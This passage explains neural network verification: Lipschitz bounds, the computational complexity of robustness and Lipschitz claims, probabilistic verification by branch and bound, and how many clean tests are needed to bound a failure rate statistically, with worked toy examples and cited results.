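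The product can greatly overstate the true rate. Suppose one layer multiplies its first value by 1 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a factor of 1, so the product is 1, but together they shrink both values to a tenth. Designers avoid this by using orthogonal layers, which preserve all distances. For example, the first layer of the small network above is orthogonal apart from a scale factor of √2. Its output layer also has a factor of √2, so the product is 2, which is exactly the network's largest rate of change in Euclidean distance. If distance is instead measured as the largest change to either input, the product is 4, although the true rate is still 2.

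A loose bound makes a classifier abstain on more inputs that it would have classified correctly. Without its faulty band, the toy classifier switches from "go" to "stop" at 0.6. Its score changes at a rate of 1, so a guarantee within 0.01 requires it to abstain on inputs from 0.59 to 0.61, or 2% of the total. If the calculated bound on that rate were 4, the classifier would have to abstain on inputs from 0.56 to 0.64, or 8% of the total.

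Constrained training may also make the network fit the data less well. In 2021, Leino and colleagues reported 77.0% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network trained with a global Lipschitz bound, and 58.4% certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 0.141. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers can exceed 95% standard accuracy, but the best of them are also much larger, so the constraint doesn't account for the whole gap.

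## How hard each universal claim is to decide

A verifier may run out of time on a global claim because it is badly designed or because the problem is hard for any verifier. Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size, whichever algorithm is used. For ReLU networks, deciding a claim about one ball is as hard in the worst case as deciding a claim about every pair of close inputs.

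### NP, co-NP and completeness

A problem is in P if some algorithm always solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in co-NP if every "no" answer has one. The standard example in NP is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", with the satisfying values serving as the proof of a "yes" answer.

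A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP has a polynomial-time translation into it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Co-NP-complete problems have the same role in co-NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of these complete problems would give one for all of them. Most researchers doubt that such an algorithm exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't. Whether it exists is the P versus NP question, which the theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), ranks as the biggest open problem in mathematics.

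### Short proofs that a claim is false

Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, proved that it is co-NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network's outputs change by at most δ within a given ball, and also to decide whether this holds around every input. Both results measure distance as the largest change in any input coordinate.

The first half of the proof shows that every false claim has a short disproof. Wurm's disproof lists whether each ReLU is on or off at a counterexample and names the output condition that fails there. It omits the counterexample's coordinates because they might need a great many digits. With the ReLU states fixed, the network is linear, so checking the disproof means deciding whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution. This is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

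In the small network with y = 1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the claim y > 0.85 is false on the square from 0.4 to 0.6. The list "first unit on, second unit off" leaves these inequalities:

0.4 ≤ x₁, x₂ ≤ 0.6

x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0

x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≤ 0

1 − (x₁ − x₂) ≤ 0.85

The point (0.6, 0.4) satisfies them all. Checking one list is quick, but a network with n units has 2ⁿ possible lists, and a verifier may have to try a large share of them. For a claim about pairs, the list must cover two copies of the network. This only doubles its length, so deciding the claim stays in co-NP.

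No known method gives every true claim a similarly short proof, and none can unless NP and co-NP are equal. The verification competition plans to make tools output checkable proofs, but some of those proofs may have to be extremely long.

### Encoding 3-SAT in a network

The second half of the proof turns any 3-SAT problem into a robustness claim. Let clip(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), which limits z to the range from 0 to 1. For each variable a, the network has one input xₐ and computes

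a⁺ = 2 ReLU(clip(xₐ) − 1/2)

a⁻ = 2 ReLU(1/2 − clip(xₐ))

At least one of the two is always 0, so an input cannot make a variable both true and false. The clause "a or b or not c" has the value clip(a⁺ + b⁺ + c⁻), and the network outputs the sum of all m clause values.

If every input is 1/2, the output is 0. If some assignment satisfies every clause, setting the true variables to 1 and the false ones to 0 gives an output of m. If no assignment does, then whatever the inputs are, at least one clause has the value 0, so the output never exceeds m − 1. The claim that no two outputs differ by more than m − 1/2 is therefore true exactly when the 3-SAT problem has no solution.

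The same network shows that claims about a ball are no easier to decide. Every assignment is at distance 1/2 from the point with all inputs at 1/2, so checking the ball of radius 1/2 around that point is enough. A smaller ball doesn't make the problem easier, because an extra first layer that stretches distances from the center fiftyfold reduces the radius to 0.01 without changing the question.

Wurm's version of self-composition builds the limit on distance into the combined network. Extra inputs tᵢ become offsets 2ε(clip(tᵢ) − 1/2) between −ε and ε, and the second copy runs at x plus these offsets. The output is the amount by which the scores differ beyond δ, so the original claim holds if it is always 0. (Wurm's formula has ε where 2ε is needed, which would cover only half the distance, but this slip does not affect the theorem.)

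### What a wider scope changes

Co-NP-completeness describes how solving time grows in the hardest cases and does not predict the time for a particular claim. In practice, a wider scope usually makes the search longer. When more inputs can vary, the weighted sum entering a ReLU has a wider range, which is more likely to include both positive and negative values. The unit's output then varies too, which widens the ranges in later layers.

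The counts by Fukuda and colleagues for two copies of a digit classifier show how quickly the possible on/off patterns multiply:

| Share of inputs that vary | Mean number of unstable units | On/off patterns for that many units |
|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 17 | about 10⁵ |
| One quarter | 36 | about 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| One half | 83 | about 10²⁵ |
| All | 406 | about 10¹²² |

Global claims are even harder to decide than the last row suggests, because both images had to stay in a small box around a seed image. On the other hand, a good verifier examines very few of these patterns. SABRE needed fewer than 80 subproblems on average for the instances it solved. However, it solved only 24 of 45 instances when all inputs varied, compared with 41 when an eighth of the inputs varied.

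### Few inputs and many layers

When a network has few inputs, most on/off patterns cannot occur. Each unit in the first hidden layer changes state along a flat boundary, and 50 such boundaries divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 regions, far fewer than the 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) conceivable patterns. A verifier could go through the regions one by one. For a claim about pairs (x, x′), it would go through pairs of regions, which squares the maximum number of cases to about 5.6 × 10¹².

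For deeper networks, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give the time for this kind of enumeration as roughly

n^((ℓ − 1)d)

where d is the number of inputs, n is the number of units per hidden layer and ℓ is the number of layers, counting the output layer. This is polynomial in n if d and ℓ are fixed, but the power can be enormous. For an ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, it comes to 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹.

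A better algorithm might take time g(d) times a fixed power of the network's size, so that adding inputs would not raise the power. Problems with such algorithms form the class FPT. Froese and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is hard for W[1], a class that contains FPT, even when the network has only one hidden layer. This problem therefore has no such algorithm unless FPT and W[1] are equal, which most theorists doubt. The output is positive for some input exactly when a simple global claim, that f(x) ≤ 0 for every x, is false.

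Depth can make a problem hard even with one input. The function 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Each time a network applies it again, the number of linear pieces doubles, so 20 layers of two units produce about a million pieces. Froese and colleagues show that the positivity question is NP-hard for deep networks with a single input. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that checking an output condition over a box is co-NP-complete even for narrow networks, with four inputs and at most four units per layer.

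### Lipschitz constants

The Lipschitz constant of a network is the smallest K that is a valid Lipschitz bound. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that deciding whether the constant for Euclidean distance is at most a given number is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues extended this to other distances, including the one measured by the largest change to any single input value. With two hidden layers, even approximating the constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard. The product of layer norms is quick to compute, so unless P = NP, no fixed factor bounds its overestimate across all networks.

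Convex networks looked like a promising exception. The function

f(x) = ReLU(a₁ · x) + … + ReLU(aₙ · x)

is convex, or bowl-shaped, so finding its minimum is easy and so is checking a claim that the output never falls below some value. Finding its steepest slope is a different problem. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, proved that deciding whether its Euclidean Lipschitz constant reaches a given threshold is NP-complete, and also W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. The constant is the length of the longest vector obtainable by adding some of the weight vectors a₁ to aₙ. With the vectors (1, −1) and (1, 1), the best choice is both, which gives (2, 0) and a constant of 2. With n vectors there are 2ⁿ choices.

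The difficulty of computing the Lipschitz constant depends on how distance is measured. For this f, the constant equals the largest output over all inputs within distance 1 of the origin, and a convex function on a region with corners is largest at a corner. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes, the region has only 2d corners, each with one input at 1 or −1 and the others at 0. If distance is the largest absolute change, there are 2ᵈ corners, which is 32 for five inputs but far too many to check for an image. A Euclidean ball has no corners, so this method doesn't apply. Froese and colleagues prove more generally that the constant can be computed in polynomial time for convex networks when distance is the sum of changes, and that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) when distance is the largest change.

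### Other distances and smooth activations

Wurm's method of disproving a claim requires a ball with flat sides. A Euclidean ball adds a quadratic inequality, so the linear program no longer suffices, although the hardness half of the proof still applies. Label robustness in a Euclidean ball is still in co-NP because, once the on/off states are fixed, finding the violating input closest to the center is a convex quadratic program, which takes polynomial time to solve. This argument does not extend to limits on Euclidean output change, where the verifier has to maximize a distance instead of minimizing one.

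Nobody knows whether any algorithm can decide all exact claims about networks with smooth activations such as tanh and the sigmoid, because these claims involve exponential functions. Bournez and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing a tolerance δ. The verifier must answer "yes" if some output comes within δ of the bad region and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away, and may give either answer in between. This version is NP-complete for networks six units wide with any of the common smooth activations. The theorem does not cover softmax or attention, so it does not directly apply to transformers.

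### Networks that run repeatedly

A controller runs its network again and again, and each output affects the next input. Bournez and colleagues study a simple version, in which a ReLU network at most four units wide turns four numbers between 0 and 1 into four new ones, which become its next input. The question is whether any starting point in one box ever leads to a point in a second, bad box. The answer depends on how the problem limits the number of steps:

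| Limit on the number of steps | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Written as a row of tally marks | NP-complete |
| Written in ordinary digits | NEXP-complete |
| None | Undecidable |

Writing the step limit in digits makes the problem harder because a 20-digit limit can allow nearly 10²⁰ steps. NEXP is like NP but allows exponential time to check a proof, and its complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. An undecidable problem has no algorithm that always gives the right answer, however long it runs.

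The proof makes the network simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The network stores the machine's tape, a string of bits, in base-4 fractions that use the digit 1 for a 0 and the digit 3 for a 1. The gap between fractions that start with 1 and fractions that start with 3 lets a continuous function read the first digit. But most points in a box are not valid codes, and one of them might reach the bad box when no machine would. The fourth number prevents this. It becomes positive if the network reads an invalid digit, and after that it never returns to 0. The bad box contains only points where this number is 0, so the network can reach the bad box exactly when the machine reaches its final state.

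In the undecidable case, the starting box is a single point, so the difficulty comes entirely from the unlimited number of steps. The result assumes exact arithmetic. A controller that stores its state as four 32-bit numbers has at most 2¹²⁸ states and must eventually repeat one, so the question is decidable in principle, though there are far too many states to search directly.

The safety rule for controllers, which requires every step from a safe set S to end in S, can be checked without the long simulation. If the controller, the model of its surroundings and S are all piecewise linear, the check is in co-NP. But some safe systems have no piecewise linear S that satisfies the rule. If they all did, a program could decide whether any such system is safe by trying every possible S while also simulating the system, and no program can decide this for all of them.

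### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP would mean only that 3-SAT takes more than polynomial time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was a stronger conjecture, that for some c > 0 every algorithm takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports, is a polynomial factor times

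2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an independent refutation, found by an internal Claude model. Both companies also produced machine-checked proofs in Lean.

The new exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, but only just. For a million variables, ignoring the hidden constant, it is still about 0.97n. The running time is also far more than polynomial, so the refutation leaves P versus NP open. The hardness results for verification rest on different assumptions:

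| Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Ball and global claims have no polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ NP |
| Lipschitz constants have no polynomial-time algorithm, even for convex networks with Euclidean distance | P ≠ NP |
| More inputs must raise the power of the network's size | FPT ≠ W[1] |
| Enumerating regions is essentially the best possible method | ETH, now false |
| For convex networks, that power must grow almost in proportion to the number of inputs | ETH, now false |
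| Repeated networks with a step limit in digits have no polynomial-time algorithm | Nothing unproved |
| Repeated networks with no step limit are undecidable | Nothing unproved |

The two results that assumed ETH come from Froese and colleagues and from Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana. Both bounds could still be true, but they need new proofs now that ETH has been refuted. ETH also implied that FPT and W[1] differ, so its refutation removes one reason for believing this but doesn't show that the classes are equal.

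Verifiers are no faster as a result. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the search method in today's practical SAT solvers. Even in theory, the gain may not carry over to neural networks. Translating a network into a 3-SAT problem requires variables for its arithmetic as well as its on/off states, and a saving measured against the total number of variables can disappear when measured against the number of unstable units.

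## Probability claims when the input distribution is known

Whether a distributional claim holds depends on the total probability of its counterexamples. If the input distribution has a formula, as with a uniform distribution over a box or Gaussian noise on a sensor reading, a verifier can bound this total without sampling. The bound is proven, so it needs no confidence level.

### Adding up the probability of proved regions

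Boetius and colleagues bound the probability that a network violates a condition using a version of branch and bound, which starts with the whole input space as one box. In each round, the algorithm takes the undecided boxes with the highest probability and uses bound propagation to compute bounds on the network's outputs for each one. A box is decided if these bounds show that the condition holds throughout it or fails throughout it. The algorithm splits the rest of these boxes in two. The failure probability is at least the total probability of the boxes where the condition fails throughout, and at most that total plus the probability of the undecided boxes.

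The toy network has s(x) = max(x − 0.6, 0.0005 − |x − 0.2005|) and a faulty band from 0.200 to 0.201, and x is uniform between 0 and 1. From 0.6 upwards, the first term alone proves the network correct, so only the inputs below 0.6 need splitting. Round 1 cuts them at 0.3. Both terms are negative between 0.3 and 0.6, so that part needs no further splitting. Round 2 cuts the rest at 0.15 and proves the lower part correct. Round 3 cuts at 0.225 and proves the upper part correct.

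| Round | Proved correct | Proved wrong | Undecided | Error rate is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 and 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 and 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 and 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.925 | 0 | 0.075 | 0 and 0.075 |
| 10 | 0.99824 | 0.00059 | 0.00117 | 0.00059 and 0.00176 |

The lower bound stays at 0 until round 10, when a box first fits entirely inside the band. The bounds from that round prove that the error rate is at most 0.002 and refute the claim that it is at most 0.0005. The algorithm never settles the claim that the rate is at most 0.001, because the true rate is exactly 0.001 and the bounds only get closer to it. Boetius and colleagues prove that their algorithm is complete if the true rate does not equal the claimed limit, and point out that a slightly stricter claim avoids such ties.

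A different distribution changes the probability of each box but not the proofs about the network. For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the interval from a to b has probability

Φ((b − μ)/σ) − Φ((a − μ)/σ)

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.05, the faulty band has probability 0.008, eight times as much as under uniform inputs. If there are several independent inputs, the probabilities of their intervals multiply. For correlated Gaussian inputs, Boetius and colleagues put an extra linear layer in front of the network that produces them from independent ones.

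The algorithm can also check claims that combine several probabilities. Demographic parity, a group fairness rule, requires a disadvantaged group's approval rate to be at least some fraction, often 0.8, of the advantaged group's rate. If the algorithm bounds the first rate between 0.30 and 0.34 and the second between 0.35 and 0.37, the ratio is at least 0.30/0.37, or about 0.81, which proves the claim for a threshold of 0.8. Unlike the rule that two applicants who differ only in gender must get the same label, demographic parity can fail even if the network never receives the sensitive attribute.

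### Why counting violations is harder than finding one

The class #P, pronounced "sharp P", is the counting version of NP and contains questions about how many solutions there are. Counting solutions is at least as hard as finding one, because a count also shows whether any exist. Counting can also be much harder. For example, if every clause in a satisfiability problem has two terms, finding a solution takes polynomial time, but counting the solutions is #P-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in #P.

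Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that counting the inputs that violate a network's specification is #P-complete. They assume that inputs lie on a finite grid, such as the numbers a computer can store, because a continuous region can contain infinitely many violations. Their proof matches each solution of a 3-SAT problem with exactly one violating input. An NP-hardness proof only has to preserve whether a solution exists, so it does not automatically establish #P-completeness.

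The 3-SAT network from the previous section outputs m, the number of clauses, exactly when its n inputs satisfy every clause. If each input is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability and the formula has N solutions, this happens with probability N/2ⁿ. Anyone who could compute this probability exactly could therefore count the solutions by multiplying it by 2ⁿ.

A single violating input is a short disproof of a safety claim, but no similarly short proof is known for an exact count of violations. One such count is the 8,951 violations that Marzari and colleagues found among 10,201 grid points for a small two-input network. Their exact method uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a region contains any violation and whether it contains any safe input. If it contains both, the method splits the region and repeats the checks on each part.

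Counting can be hard even for networks with only one input if they are deep. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved that counting is #P-complete for networks with one input and three units per layer, when the input comes from a special set of 2ⁿ points. Deciding whether more than half of these points give an output of 0 is complete for PP, the class of majority questions. Whether both results extend to all real inputs between 0 and 1 is an open problem.

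### Input dimensions and run times

A verifier can often save computation by bounding a violation rate instead of calculating it exactly. Boetius and colleagues tested this on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, with inputs distributed uniformly over the region where one safety property applies. For one network, they bounded the violation rate between 0.17% and 2.92% in 10 seconds, and between 1.12% and 1.75% in an hour, on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. Calculating the exact rate, 1.43%, took almost nine hours on a graphics processor in Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023), *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing*.

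Run time depends more on the number of inputs than on the number of hidden units. Boetius and colleagues checked demographic parity on networks that predict income from census data. With ten hidden units, the check took less than 30 minutes for up to seven inputs, but more than an hour for eight, which have 2.4 billion possible combinations. With four inputs, increasing the number of hidden units to as many as 10,000 made little difference to the run time. But the larger networks were no more accurate on this task, so they may have learned rules as simple as those the smaller networks learned.

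For Gaussian inputs, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that splits the input space into boxes. The method uses samples to decide where to split, but counts only boxes that bound propagation has proved safe or unsafe. On nine ACAS Xu networks, it left between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability undecided after one to six minutes. On rocket-landing controllers with nine inputs, it left between 8% and 65% undecided, but it stopped within 34 seconds because it did not split boxes with a probability below 0.001.

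Images have far too many inputs for this kind of splitting. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, split on whether a ReLU unit is on or off instead. They tested whether the network keeps its answer with probability at least 0.95 when small Gaussian noise is added to a correctly classified input. The table shows the share of cases that each approach settled within two minutes, using the better of their two versions:

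| Networks | Inputs | Splitting inputs | Splitting ReLU units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92.5% | 48.4% |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 41.5% | 99.8% |
| Handwritten digits, with extra unstable units | 784 | 18.8% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

The gain on CIFAR-100 is smaller than it looks because an older method that uses linear bounds without splitting settled 49% of the cases. Splitting on ReLU units produces regions that are not boxes, and their probabilities are slow to calculate, so Wang and Tsiotras estimated them by sampling the noise. The resulting certificates are statistical, with confidence above 99.99% in nearly every case.

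Exact methods are most useful when violations are very rare. In *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools*, a million random inputs to a small three-input network produced no violations, while exact counting gave a violation rate of 0.00012%. This is weak evidence against sampling, because a million inputs would contain 1.2 violations on average, and about 30% of such samples would contain none. A proper confidence bound would allow for this.

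### When most of a ball is safe

A tester can also choose a known distribution over the ball around one input, which leads to a weaker version of local robustness:

Pr[f(x′) = f(x₀)] ≥ 1 − p, where x′ is a random point in the ball around x₀

In 2018, Webb and colleagues proposed measuring robustness by a probability of this kind. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, use "adversarial density" for the share of the ball where the label changes. The pointwise claim fails for the toy network in the ball of radius 0.1 around 0.25, but the adversarial density there is 0.001/0.2, or 0.5%, so the probability claim holds for p = 0.01.

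Adversarial density can rank networks differently from the distance to the nearest error. One network may have an error very close to x₀ but few others, while a second has no close errors but is wrong on most of the ball. Baluta and colleagues point out that the first is the better base for randomized smoothing, because most noisy copies of x₀ still get the right label. They check the density by sampling, which needs no access to the network's internals and works for large networks.

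In high dimensions, a low density of errors in a ball is almost no evidence about how the network behaves near the center. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, halving the radius of a per-pixel ball leaves 2⁻³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻⁹²⁵, of its volume. A network could be wrong on nearly all of this smaller ball without measurably changing the density. Baluta and colleagues found that the radius at which the density becomes noticeable correlates strongly with the distances at which attacks succeed, but they warn that this radius is not the distance to the nearest error.

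### Networks with random or uncertain weights

Some networks are themselves random. A Bayesian neural network draws its weights from a distribution on each run, and a dropout network switches off units at random. Ordinary bound propagation could treat these random choices as unknowns, but the bounds would often be too loose. Take a network with output y = 1 − 2dx, where x is between 0 and 0.6 and d is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The lowest possible output is −0.2, but the average output for any fixed x is at least 0.4. Only a method that uses the probabilities of d can prove that this average is always positive.

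Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) developed a method for verifying claims about the distribution of a random network's outputs in *Make Sure You're Unsure*. One such claim is that the correct label has the highest average score for every input in a ball. They attach a penalty function to each layer, which splits the calculation into one optimization problem per layer. Any choice of functions gives a valid upper bound on the worst violation, so they can search for functions that make the bound tight.

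For a Bayesian network that classifies handwritten digits, this raised certified accuracy from 60.2% to 74.6%. Berrada and colleagues also tested whether a dropout network for CIFAR-10 gives less confident answers on unfamiliar images, even after small changes to them. They measured the chance that a familiar image gets higher confidence than an unfamiliar one. The guaranteed minimum rose from 0% to 29%, which is still below the 50% that assigning confidence at random would achieve.

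If the weights are uncertain but have no known distribution, the claim has to hold for every value within a tolerance. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that checking this can be at least as hard as any problem in NP, however small the tolerance, even for a network with no activation functions. With fixed weights, such a network is linear and can be checked in polynomial time. Once the weights can vary, values from different layers multiply, and the question becomes whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The case where every weight varies separately within its own interval is still open.

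### Generative models as substitute distributions

Nobody has a formula for the probability of a photograph, a traffic scene or a message from a user. The true distribution of census records is also unknown, so Boetius and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the records and used it as the input distribution in their fairness proofs. If that model misrepresents how age and education are related, the real approval rates may differ from the proved ones.

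For images, the substitute can be a generative model G, a network that turns a short list of random numbers z into an image. Since z has a known distribution, usually Gaussian, the combined network f(G(z)) has a known input distribution too. The claim becomes

Pr[Q(G(z), f(G(z)))] ≥ 1 − p, where z is drawn from that known distribution

The verifier now has to split the few values in z instead of thousands of pixels. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) joins an image generator to a driving controller in this way, but it checks whole regions of z and does not calculate probabilities.

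Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, also require safety for every z in a box. In earlier generators, z had no direct physical meaning, so a proof over a range of z did not correspond to a clear range of conditions. They trained a generator whose z consists of physical quantities, such as lighting. They then determined, for over 80% of starting states, whether an emergency-braking system was safe when its controller used color images. They state that such a guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the model is faithful. Because the generator learned from simulated camera images, the simulator must also be accurate for the result to apply to a real car.

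Text is a partial exception, because a language model assigns an exact probability to every possible message. But this is the probability that the model would write the message, which may be very different from the probability that a user would type it.

A valid proof can miss a fault in the toy network in this way. Suppose a generative model produces inputs between 0 and 1 but never any between 0.19 and 0.21. Branch and bound would correctly prove that the error rate under this model is 0. If real inputs were spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the network would be wrong on one in every thousand, and no further analysis of the network and the generative model alone could reveal these errors.

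## Probability claims when only samples are available

Mangal and colleagues wrote in 2019 that an unknown distribution is "likely to be the common case". A tester can still collect real inputs, run the network on them and count the failures. This works for a network of any size and doesn't require knowing or assuming a formula for the distribution. But the result always carries some risk of error, and the number of tests needed grows quickly as the claimed failure rate falls.

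### Why samples cannot settle the claim

Let B be the set of inputs on which a network f fails, and suppose B is not empty. Let D₀ be a distribution that never produces an input from B, and let D₁ draw from D₀ with probability 1 − p and from B with probability p. The failure rate is 0 under D₀ and p under D₁, so the claim that it is at most p/2 is true for D₀ and false for D₁.

A tester draws n inputs without knowing which of the two distributions produces them. Under D₁, the whole sample misses B with probability

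(1 − p)ⁿ

When that happens, the sample looks exactly like one from D₀, so no calculation on it can reveal the difference. If the tester approves the network with probability a under D₀, then the probability of a wrong approval under D₁ is at least a(1 − p)ⁿ. This bound is above 0 for every finite n, so a sample can never prove the claim.

It can make a wrong approval unlikely. For a tester who approves after every clean sample, keeping the risk at or below δ requires (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ, or

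n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − p)) ≈ ln(1/δ)/p

Knowing the weights does not help, because the network is the same in both cases. Someone with the weights of the toy network could find its faulty band, from 0.200 to 0.201, without running any tests. But the failure rate depends on how often real inputs fall in the band, and the weights don't show that.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) applies the same calculation to two models under one test distribution. The models behave identically except on inputs that have probability p in testing, so a tester who sees only outputs again needs about ln(1/δ)/p samples to tell them apart. Access to the weights could help here, because the two models' weights differ.

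The argument fails if B is empty, because we then cannot construct D₁. This is why a global proof settles the distributional claim without sampling.

A proof that covers only part of the input space helps less. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines proofs and sampling for ordinary programs whose input distribution is known. In its example, a proof covers all inputs below 50, and the remaining inputs have a total probability of 0.0057. Testing only those inputs makes each test about 176 times as informative. If the distribution is unknown, the tester also has to estimate how often inputs fall outside the proved region, and the limit of about ln(1/δ)/p applies again. The proof still saves work, because nobody has to judge the outputs for inputs inside the region.

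### How many clean tests a claim needs

The standard way to turn a count of failures into a bound is the Clopper–Pearson interval. If k of n tests fail, the upper bound is the failure rate u at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ:

Σ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed over i from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. If the true failure rate were above u, the probability of seeing k or fewer failures would be below δ. The lower bound is derived the same way, using the probability of k or more failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) uses both bounds and allows each an error probability of δ/2. A safety claim usually needs only the upper bound, which can then be computed with the full δ.

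With no failures, the equation reduces to (1 − u)ⁿ = δ, so

u = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ)/n

At 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is about 3, so the bound is about 3/n. *R-BED* (2026) reports that 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials bound the rate below 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, respectively, at this confidence level. Lower confidence needs fewer tests. For example, *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates control policies in simulation, gives about 45 clean runs to bound the rate below 5% at 90% confidence.

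Each failure makes the bound weaker, as these figures for 95% confidence show:

| Failures seen | Upper bound after 1,000 tests | Tests needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 0.47% | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 0.63% | about 6,290 |
| 5 | 1.05% | about 10,510 |
| 10 | 1.69% | about 16,960 |

The toy network's error rate under uniform inputs is 0.001, so 1,000 random tests all miss the faulty band with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A tester who saw no failures would correctly report an upper bound of 0.30% on the error rate, but would be wrong to conclude that the network makes no errors.

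To show that a network fails at most once in a million inputs, a tester needs about three million clean tests. One million clean tests only show that the rate is at most about three in a million. If people use the network a billion times a day, that bound allows about 3,000 failures a day, though the real number could be zero.

Tests need far more samples when the true rate is close to the limit. Baluta and colleagues calculate that simple estimation would need over 55 million samples to determine, with 99% confidence, whether a rate is below 10% or above 10.1%. Their method stops much earlier when the rate is far from the limit.

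Clean results are also poor evidence of improvement when failures are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, using 520 tests. A clean result is only about 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, it is nearly 14 times as likely at the lower one.

### Two probabilities in one statement

The statement "with 95% confidence, the failure rate is at most 0.3%" contains two probabilities. The 0.3% is an upper bound on the probability that the network fails on a future input. The 95% refers to the random draw of the test set, meaning that if a tester repeated the procedure with new samples, at least 95% of the resulting bounds would be correct.

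Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% takes 2.3 times as many failure-free tests, whereas lowering the claimed failure rate by a factor of ten takes ten times as many.

The 95% is the probability that testing exposes a network with a failure rate just above 0.3%, not the probability that an approved network is good. If a company tests 100 such networks on 1,000 inputs each, about five will show no failures by chance, and every approval will be wrong. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, contrast this classical confidence with Bayesian confidence, which is the probability that the failure rate is low. Calculating that probability requires a prior belief about the rate.

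### What the calculation assumes

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ requires an i.i.d. sample. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that decides whether a car should carry out a planned maneuver. It describes the i.i.d. assumption as "only approximate, at best", because successive decisions on a journey are related. In an extreme case, 3,000 video frames might come from 30 clips, with all the frames in a clip succeeding or failing together. The tester then has only 30 independent tests, and the bound on p is 9.5% instead of 0.1%. The test inputs must also come from the distribution met in use, so the bound may not hold if conditions change or an attacker chooses the inputs.

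*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that tests support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that was tested. After a network is retrained, the count of failure-free tests restarts from zero unless there is other evidence that the retraining did no harm.

The person or program judging the tests must also recognize failures reliably. If the judge notices each failure with probability 1/2, the bound doubles to about 6/n, and if it never notices one kind of failure, clean tests provide no evidence about that kind. Judging can be difficult even with complete records. For example, when the monitor makes a car brake, an assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. Salako and Muhammad also show that records which do not separate false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries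 to use them cautiously.

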